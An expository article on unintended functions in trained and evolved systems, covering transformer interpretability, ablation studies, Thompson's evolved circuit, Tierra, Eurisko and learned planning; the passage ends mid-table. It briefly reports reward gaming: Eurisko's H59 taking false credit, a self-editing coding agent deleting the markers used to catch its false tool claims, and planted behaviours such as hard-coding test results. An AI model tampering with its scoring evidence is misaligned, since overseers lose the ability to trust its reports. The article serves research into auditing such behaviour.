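# Unintended Functions in Trained Systems, and Why They Are Hard to Remove

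## What is an unintended subroutine in a trained system?

A trained system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Its designers specify what it should score well on but rarely how it should do the work, so it develops unintended functions. An unintended function is anything that a trained, evolved or self-modified system does internally that its designers did not specify. The term covers clever methods, harmful habits, and internal activity that makes no difference to anyone.

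Most of the evidence comes from neural networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reviewed research into how these networks work inside in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### How training sets the parameters

The designers of a network choose an architecture (the fixed pattern of arithmetic), a body of data and a score. The architecture does not set the values of the numbers used in that arithmetic, which are called parameters, or weights. Even a small language model today has a billion or more of them. Training starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent. For every parameter, a computer works out which direction of change would improve the score on a batch of data. It then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions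 and repeats the process many thousands of times. If two very different internal methods earn the same score, nothing in the score favours either.

Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes in turning an input into an output. They differ with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

For a language model, the score is usually a loss, so lower is better. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with perplexity 14 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 14 tokens. A loss of 2.67 corresponds to a perplexity of about 14, and a loss of 3.76 to about 43.

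### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture through its residual stream, a running vector for each token. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer then adds two kinds of output to it.

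Attention heads make one kind. At a given token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of their vectors after a learned transformation, and adds the result to the stream. This is how information moves from one word to another. The feed-forward block makes the other kind of addition, at each token separately. It consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from the current vector, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the vector for a token is simply a sum:

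final vector = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all feed-forward outputs

A final matrix turns that sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large change in one entry changes the scaled values of all the others.

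*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components in different layers communicate only through the residual stream. This makes the architecture easy to describe, but individual parts are hard to isolate because all their outputs are added to the same sum. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that this complicates attributing a later effect to one neuron.

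Researchers who study these parts use ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component of a trained system to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average or something subtler, and the choice affects the result. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which copies from earlier text. One attention head records at each token which token came before it. A later head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a program file has already contained "public static", then at the next "public" the circuit makes "static" more likely.

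A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. This definition is not settled. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for human-interpretable properties of the input, while *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that a satisfying formal definition is elusive.

### In what sense does a network have subroutines?

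In ordinary software, a subroutine is a named block of code that a programmer can delete to see what breaks. A network has no such blocks, so "subroutine" here means a job that some part or pattern of the network's computation does. Whether that job is done by a part that could be cut out is an empirical question, and the answer varies from job to job.

Single neurons and attention heads are poor candidates for subroutines because they typically respond to several unrelated features, and whole layers are too coarse. (The leading hypothesis is that this mixing occurs because networks store more features than they have dimensions.) *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore defines a module by its function, as the subset of weights responsible for a particular job.

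Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested that idea in *Break It Down*. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures, three of which obeyed a two-part rule such as "one shape is inside the other, and the two are in contact". They then searched for a small subset of the weights that could judge "inside" but not "contact", deleted it from the full network, and checked whether the network lost "inside" and kept "contact". It often did, and a small language model tested on grammatical agreement gave similarly clean separations. But in one image network trained on a rule about number and contact, this method could remove the contact subroutine, which sat in a small subnetwork, but not the number subroutine, which was spread diffusely.

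Two jobs in a network can be separable along combinations of neurons even when deleting individual neurons can't separate them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation: one ablation that harms task A and spares task B, and another that does the reverse. In networks with one common type of neuron, choosing which neurons to delete gave a dissociation score of 0.00, because damage to other tasks swamped any selective effect. The researchers then looked for combinations of neurons to delete, in effect rotating the coordinate system before the ablation. This raised the score to 0.37 with a pure rotation and 0.47 with a more general linear map.

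So a failed deletion may mean only that someone removed the wrong parts. Both methods also require the experimenter to specify the function in advance and have examples that exercise it, which Lepori and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach. This makes unintended functions hard to study, because nobody can write such examples for a function they don't know is there.

### Four kinds of unintended function

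Some unintended functions are useful. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers by waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood the method only afterward. It gets the sums right, so nobody has a reason to remove it.

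Others are by-products of training. When engineers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset, they can leave a trace that serves none of their purposes. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. Even on random web text unrelated to the topic, the activations had shifted in a consistent direction, and amplifying the shift made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. A by-product can still affect a model's performance. When the team removed the shift, performance on the fine-tuning data fell and performance on unrelated text improved. The attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning, also looks like a by-product at first sight.

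Some unintended subroutines are unwanted, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a mild case to its source. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. As mentions rose under the Nerdy instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The designers had specified a reward for one setting, but had not specified that the models should mention goblins there or elsewhere.

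Finally, researchers plant some functions on purpose, as stand-ins for unintended ones. *AuditBench* (2026) presents a suite of models with 14 hidden behaviours. These include writing fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and giving nothing but positive feedback to users who are researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

### What planted behaviours can stand in for

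Planting a behaviour in a model is useful because researchers then know the right answer. If an auditing method reports that the model favours Italian food, they can check this against the preference they planted. They have no known answer to check against when a behaviour arises naturally. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that when a model appears to deceive "in the wild", there are so many rival explanations that even labelling the example correctly is hard, and researchers can't grade a detector against labels that may be wrong.

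Narrowly fine-tuned models are less realistic test cases. Minder and colleagues gave an automated investigator access to the activation shifts they had found, and it identified the specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than investigators that could only chat with the model. This could mean that the method works very well, or that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, which favours the second explanation.

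In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion directly. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small language models, and tuned the training so that the different versions of a quirk showed up about equally often in the models' answers. The results from four tools for reading a model's internals varied widely with the training method. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data rather than adding it afterwards, often produced the behaviours that were hardest to find.

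Crude planting can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model around it, so results on planted behaviours are not always an upper bound on how well a method will work on natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 released models with planted decision rules and found that the planting had damaged them. They scored 85.7% of the original model's level on a test of chat quality, and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The team then trained the same rules in again with a gentler method. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens, a standard tool that converts intermediate activations into guesses at the next word, also improved most at recovering the rule. Results on planted behaviours are still useful, but a method that works on one training recipe needs testing on several before anyone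 trusts it on a natural case.

### Removal after training and absence during training

If ablating a part ruins a model, then that model, as trained, needs the part. The ablation does not show whether a model trained without the part could have done as well. The rest of the network took shape around the part during training, so later components may depend on its output for reasons that have little to do with the task.

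Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, drew this distinction and ran an experiment that earlier work had not. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. Earlier researchers had shown that pruning these heads from a finished model hurts performance more than pruning others. Chen and colleagues considered that weak evidence, since a part can look essential merely because it is entangled with the rest of the model. They trained new models from scratch, with a penalty in the loss that discouraged attention between grammatically related words.

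Models trained under a permanent penalty never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities, so the specialised heads seem to matter for learning grammar as well as for using it. However, a model penalised for only its first 3,000 steps did better than an ordinary one at 100,000 steps. The advantage was no longer significant in longer runs.

The induction circuit came out differently. It forms abruptly, at the same time as a sharp fall in the loss, and an influential hypothesis held that its formation drives a wide range of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed much of the incentive to form it. They trained a one-billion-parameter model whose loss ignored every token that copying could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. On sequences of random tokens repeated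 twice, which only copying can solve, accuracy ended 66% below that of an ordinary model. (Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in a shorter run, so the choice of tokens mattered.)

The model could still infer from "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing" that Egypt calls for Cairo. Across 34 such tasks, in which the answer generally has to come from the model's own knowledge, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never included the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model had earned part of its original score by copying answers from the prompt, using as a shortcut the same function that helps it with repetitive text.

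This is decent evidence that a model can acquire the ability with much less of the circuit. It is weaker evidence that a model can do so with none of it, because the altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main results also rest on a single random seed. Early in training, the change also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, because such text repeats itself constantly and copying is a good way to predict it. At step 5,000, the altered model's loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the unaltered model.

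A part might also be needed during learning but unnecessary afterwards. Other researchers had found correlational signs of this in induction heads, some of which seemed to turn into different, more important heads during training. But those more important heads still developed in Şahin and colleagues' altered model, which is evidence that they don't need a full-strength induction circuit to form first.

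Someone who finds an unwanted function in a finished model mainly needs to know what happens when it is removed, and an ablation that tests this is easy to run. Finding out what happens when a part is absent from the start requires a new training run for each part. Most of that evidence therefore comes from models like these two, which are far smaller than the systems that companies deploy.

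## What happens when programs evolve or rewrite their own parts?

Researchers found unintended functions long before today's language models. In the 1980s and 1990s, several let programs and circuits change by trial and selection, then discovered working parts that nobody had designed. These systems were small, so researchers could often take them apart and see what each piece did.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

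Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring can be reset by software. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell connected to its four neighbours, and could compute a simple logical function of their signals and also pass a signal straight across. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, configured the 100 cells. No setting could damage the chip, so any string was safe to try.

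The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made it easy to time the input. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, but the periods the circuit had to tell apart were about 100,000 times longer.

A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best old ones, started from 50 random strings. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

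fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The best circuit's bit string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 strings came from parents picked with a bias towards high scores. The algorithm usually spliced two parents together, and it flipped 2.7 bits per string on average.

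Thompson adjusted the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that just connects its input to its output would score zero. Such a circuit is useless, but with both constants set to 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the measurement gave it a score slightly above zero, and the population could not evolve beyond it.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Earlier generations had produced waveforms that, he writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers use the transistors in a logic gate as switches, either fully on or fully off. The score did not require this, and the waveforms suggest that the circuit was also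 using the voltages in between.

### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson then traced every path through wires and cells that led to the output, and discarded everything else. This left about half of the circuit.

He also ran an ablation on the whole circuit. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped. It repeated this with other cells to build up the largest set that could be clamped together without lowering the score.

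The program clamped too many cells. Some cells in the top-left corner each had an effect too small for the tests to detect, even though these tests were longer than the ones used during evolution. Once the program had clamped all of them, the circuit performed noticeably worse. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for rare stray pulses. So even a careful search can miss useful parts if each contributes less than the noise in the test.

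Of the thirty-two cells that survived, some had no connected path to the output. The tracing step had ruled these out, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top-left corner did slight damage, causing stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one in the bottom-right corner did severe damage, although no neighbouring cell took its computed output as an input. (Two working connections also ran through that cell, but the clamp was on its computed output.) Thompson shades the unconnected cells grey in a diagram but doesn't give a count in the text. The popular figure of five comes from retellings.

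He proposes that these cells affected their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring, perhaps the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he reports no experiment to decide between the two. Either would explain why tracing the wires failed. A wiring diagram lists only the interactions that the chip's designers intended, but selection acted on the physical chip and could favour circuits that used other interactions.

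The same freedom made the circuit depend on the conditions in which it had evolved. It had evolved at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. He then cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, and the output for the 1 kHz tone began jumping briefly to 5 volts. The circuit could time its input only by the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

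Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best in the original region lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another worked perfectly.

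The clamping test shows that the finished circuit needed its unconnected cells. The move shows that the task did not depend on the quirks of one patch of silicon, since a close relative of the best circuit did nearly as well elsewhere. Neither experiment shows whether a circuit could have evolved without such hidden interactions. Thompson planned to make evolved circuits more robust by changing the selection rather than repairing the result. He would score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a trick that worked on only one chip would add little to the score.

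### Idle code in evolved programs

In ordinary software, the programming language determines which instructions can affect which, so hidden physical coupling of this kind is not a problem. Researchers in genetic programming, which breeds computer programs through a similar process of selection, can therefore often prove that a piece of code is idle. They call such code an intron, after the stretches of a gene that a cell cuts out before making a protein. A simple example is an instruction that stores a number no later instruction reads.

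Evolved programs fill up with introns, instructions that have no effect on the program's output, even though nobody asks for them. Deleting introns just before a program runs is safe because its answer stays the same. It can also be useful. In *On Linear Genetic Programming*, Brameier (2004) studied programs that are plain sequences of instructions and found that detecting and skipping introns made scoring much faster.

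While a population is still evolving, though, introns can affect how well a program's descendants do, despite contributing nothing to its output. Crossover, the splicing of two parent programs, often cuts through working code and ruins it. If a program consists mostly of introns, a random cut is more likely to land somewhere harmless. Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1995), in *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, argue that introns protect good code by keeping useful blocks intact and by shielding whole programs. When they supplied ready-made introns, these partly replaced the ones that arose naturally, and in some situations the programs scored and generalised better.

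Thompson raises a related possibility, that his circuit's working core is small because populations under this kind of algorithm can drift towards designs that random mutation is less likely to damage. A design that relies on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm.

Introns also make programs grow, which wastes computing time. Harries and Smith found in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes* (1998) that removing introns slowed this growth but did not stop it, because introns were not its only cause. Brameier had more success by changing the process that produces introns. When the algorithm made the smallest possible changes and rejected any that left a program's behaviour the same, the programs might not grow at all.

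### Parasites in Tierra

Whether an instruction is idle also depends on what else can read it. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of self-copying programs. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and designed it only to copy itself. Tierra flips bits at random and deletes programs when memory fills up, usually starting with old or error-prone ones.

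In that first program, 48 of the 80 instructions are "no-operations", which make the processor do nothing. They are still essential because groups of four serve as labels. The program finds its beginning, end and copying routine by searching memory for the matching pattern.

Ray (1995), in *parasites*, shows what happens when a single bit flip changes the label for the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, the label for the end of the program. The program now measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions into its offspring, leaving out the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But Tierra allows programs to run each other's code, though not to overwrite it, so when the offspring searches for the missing routine, it can find and use a neighbour's. Parasites of this kind typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

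Some programs soon became resistant to the parasites, and some parasites got around the resistance. Later, programs appeared whose copying routine never returned control to the program that called it. A parasite that ran this routine ended up with the other program's location and size in its registers, and from then on copied that program instead of itself. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some of their descendants could reproduce only next to programs like themselves.

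Tierra's parasites harm their neighbours but can benefit the system as a whole by helping more types of program survive. Ray turned mutation off and started a community of 20 types of self-copying program, each a different length. Without parasites, only the eight shortest types remained at the end. When he started the same community again with one type of parasite added, 16 types remained, counting the parasite. He compares this to a keystone species, whose presence keeps many others going. This is only one comparison between two runs, and it concerns a community that never had parasites rather than one that lost them.

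### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

In the systems described so far, changes were random and selection determined which ones were kept. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that changed itself in a more directed way. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try generalising it". It stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so they could examine, alter and create other heuristics. Each had a score of up to 1,000, called its worth, which rose or fell with how useful the heuristic had been.

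The method could produce good results that nobody had planned. Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for a war game with a rulebook of more than 100 pages, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Most of its discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

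Eurisko also found loopholes in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team could not see why H59 was so valuable, so they watched it closely. Whenever Eurisko produced a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

A programmer can easily delete one heuristic, but Lenat struggled to prevent this "generic type of finessing" because another heuristic could come to do the same thing. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

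Lenat also describes a stranger bug. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", a heuristic arose for eliminating all machine-created heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was itself machine-created, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first, which ended the problem. As Lenat says, this was luck. If Eurisko had deleted heuristics in a different order, it could have lost much of what it had learned before reaching the one responsible.

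Eurisko could sometimes detect and remove its own mistakes. It once changed an "and" to an "or" in the conditions of a heuristic called H12, to make it apply more widely. The conditions were then met far more often, but the heuristic was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote rules against similar changes, giving each rule only some chance of being followed because most were probably too strict. This worked because the altered heuristic was a separate item with its own performance record.

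Eurisko had less success with larger pieces of code. Lenat had hoped that it would usefully rewrite its own control code, but he reports that the attempts "always resulted in bugs". He describes large programs as having thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is likely to produce an error rather than something new. To fix this, he divided heuristics into many small slots, each with a known purpose, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. After that, a high proportion of changes produced something useful. The pieces were easier to alter because people had designed them that way, whereas selection produced Thompson's circuit without such boundaries.

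All of this is Lenat's own account of a process he took part in. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited the first tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. The paper therefore can't show how many rules like H59 would have built up if nobody had been deleting them.

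### Coding agents that edit themselves

Recent coding agents have revived Lenat's idea, using a language model to make the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented one of the best known, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and changes the ordinary code around the model, including the agent's tools, instructions and order of steps. The agent proposes an edit to this code, the system tests the new version on programming tasks, and working versions go into an archive from which later ones can branch. Some of the changes were improvements that the researchers had not specified, such as better tools for editing files.

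The researchers also tried to use the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used a tool when they had not. Their scoring function detected false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. As with Eurisko's H59, the code being scored could alter the evidence used to score it.

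Such a change is easier to undo than the equivalent change in a neural network. The archive keeps earlier versions, so a researcher can read the lines that differ between an agent and its parent, and go back to the parent if necessary. Developers can save earlier copies of a network too, but the difference between two copies is a long list of slightly altered numbers, many of which serve several functions at once. Going back to the older copy also discards everything useful the network learned in between. With code, a researcher may be able to reverse one edit and keep the later ones, if none of them depends on it.

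Version records help only if the system cannot falsify them. Eurisko recorded which person or heuristic had created each concept, the kind of record someone would want when tracing a bad change. One heuristic, H59, gained a top rating by tampering with the credit for discoveries. The archive and the scoring code therefore need to be stored where the agent cannot change them, for the same reason that Lenat needed a protected level in Eurisko.

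## What unplanned functions form inside neural networks, and why?

Evolution keeps or discards whole programs based on their scores, while gradient descent adjusts the computations inside a single network. If a half-formed computation makes the next token slightly easier to predict, training strengthens it, whether or not anyone intended it.

The loss also depends only on the output, so a side effect of a computation persists unless it makes the training predictions worse. If two methods predict equally well, the loss does not determine which one the network learns.

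### Induction heads

The induction circuit, which copies from earlier text, shows how a useful function can form from parts that nobody assigned to it. For example, the model may have to predict what follows the second A in a text that runs A B … A. In an attention head, each token's vector produces a "query" and a "key", and the head gives most weight to earlier tokens whose keys match the current token's query.

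1. At B, a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it, and adds a record to B's residual stream that A came before.
2. A head in a later layer builds its keys from such records, so B's key now amounts to "follows A".
3. At the second A, the later head's query amounts to "A". This matches B's key, so most of the attention goes to B.
4. The later head copies B's identity into the residual stream at the second A, which raises the logit for B.

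The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it is not a memorised table of word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different version in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that makes the same prediction. In that version, the early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one.

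Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot pass information from one attention layer to the next, never developed induction heads or in-context learning. When the researchers let each key include part of the previous token's key, a step that otherwise requires a head in an earlier layer, one-layer models developed in-context learning too.

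The new copying function also introduced errors. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Training kept the function because it improved predictions far more often than it made them worse.

Some induction heads do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that repeats random sequences also helps with translation. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word in the current one.

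Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Deleting these heads from small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. They had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

Later ablations in larger models support part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off every induction head in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested the models on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest kept a little of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads did little damage. But in the training experiment by Şahin and colleagues described earlier, a model with a much weaker induction circuit still did many in-context tasks almost as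 well as an ordinary one. The 2022 hypothesis seems to hold for repeated patterns but not for all in-context learning.

Researchers have also begun to explain when the circuit appears. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional region of the parameter space, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the circuit's emergence. The time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples that time.

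### Addition on a circle

Researchers understand the induction circuit well only in small models. They have a more complete account of the networks that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, and worked out its method from the weights.

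The method turns each number into an angle. For a clock with *P* hours, a "hand" of frequency *k* moves through *w* = 2π*k*/*P* per hour. The network's embedding stores the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb* for the two inputs *a* and *b*. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them using the school identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

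The output weights then score each candidate answer *c* by summing cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) over several frequencies *w*. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

An ordinary 12-hour clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take 9 + 5, and a hand that moves 30° per hour. Nine is at 270° and five at 150°. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. On this hand alone, the right answer scores 1 but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding a second hand that moves 150° per hour separates them:

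| Candidate answer | 30° hand | 150° hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On a clock with 113 hours, a single slow hand would barely distinguish neighbouring answers. The network in the main experiment used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

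An ablation confirmed that the network depended on these five frequencies. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

The network first memorised the sums it was trained on, which were 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the rest. Only after around 10,000 passes through the data did it become accurate on sums it had never seen, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorising and the trigonometric method both give correct answers on the training data, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favoured the trigonometric method. Without such a penalty, grokking did not occur. The trigonometric circuit had been growing gradually alongside the memorised answers, and the jump came when weight decay removed those answers.

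Training can remove internal machinery as well as build it, but weight decay penalises weights for their size, regardless of whether anybody wants the function they implement. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorising and generalising circuits as competing ways to lower the same loss.

Networks can also generalise using methods other than the "clock" method above. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues found some networks using a different algorithm, which they named "pizza", and some running several algorithms in parallel. Someone who deleted one of these parallel algorithms might see little change and wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

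### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Planning is much more general than copying or adding. The best evidence that networks can learn to plan on their own comes from games, where researchers know what a plan should look like.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a neural network with a conventional program that searches through possible continuations. The researchers used only the network, which has 109 million parameters and picks a move after processing the position once. It was trained on data from an earlier model's searches, so its task included predicting the results of search, but nobody specified that it should look ahead to do this.

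In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. To test whether Leela represents the rook move while choosing the knight move, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations the square where White's second move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles that Leela solves, compared with 15% when trained on a randomly initialised network.

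A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, the team made small changes to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then copied Leela's activations for a single square from the altered board to the original. Leela handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so this changes only what the network has stored about that square.

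When the researchers did this to the landing square of White's second move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square and the first move's landing square, which obviously matter, the most influential square produced an average fall of only 0.55.

The team also found one attention head that often carries information from the later landing square to the earlier one. When they set only that connection to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing all 4,095 of the head's other connections had a much smaller effect.

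These results show that the network uses information about a future move in choosing the present one. The team tested 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and the weaker network did not. They studied one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does consider alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override what the network works out by looking ahead.

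In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a fuller form of planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned from reward, and its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its moves.

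The researchers used probes to predict, from the activations for each square, whether the agent would later step there and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes, which appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changed when they led nowhere. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

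Such routes could still be a by-product of whatever chose the moves. To test this, the team built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They edited the plan by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the agent relied on the plan, it should then take the long route. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it did, for edits at the first and last of the network's three layers. The comparison edits used random vectors of similar size.

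| Edit | First layer, probe vectors | First layer, random vectors | Last layer, probe vectors | Last layer, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
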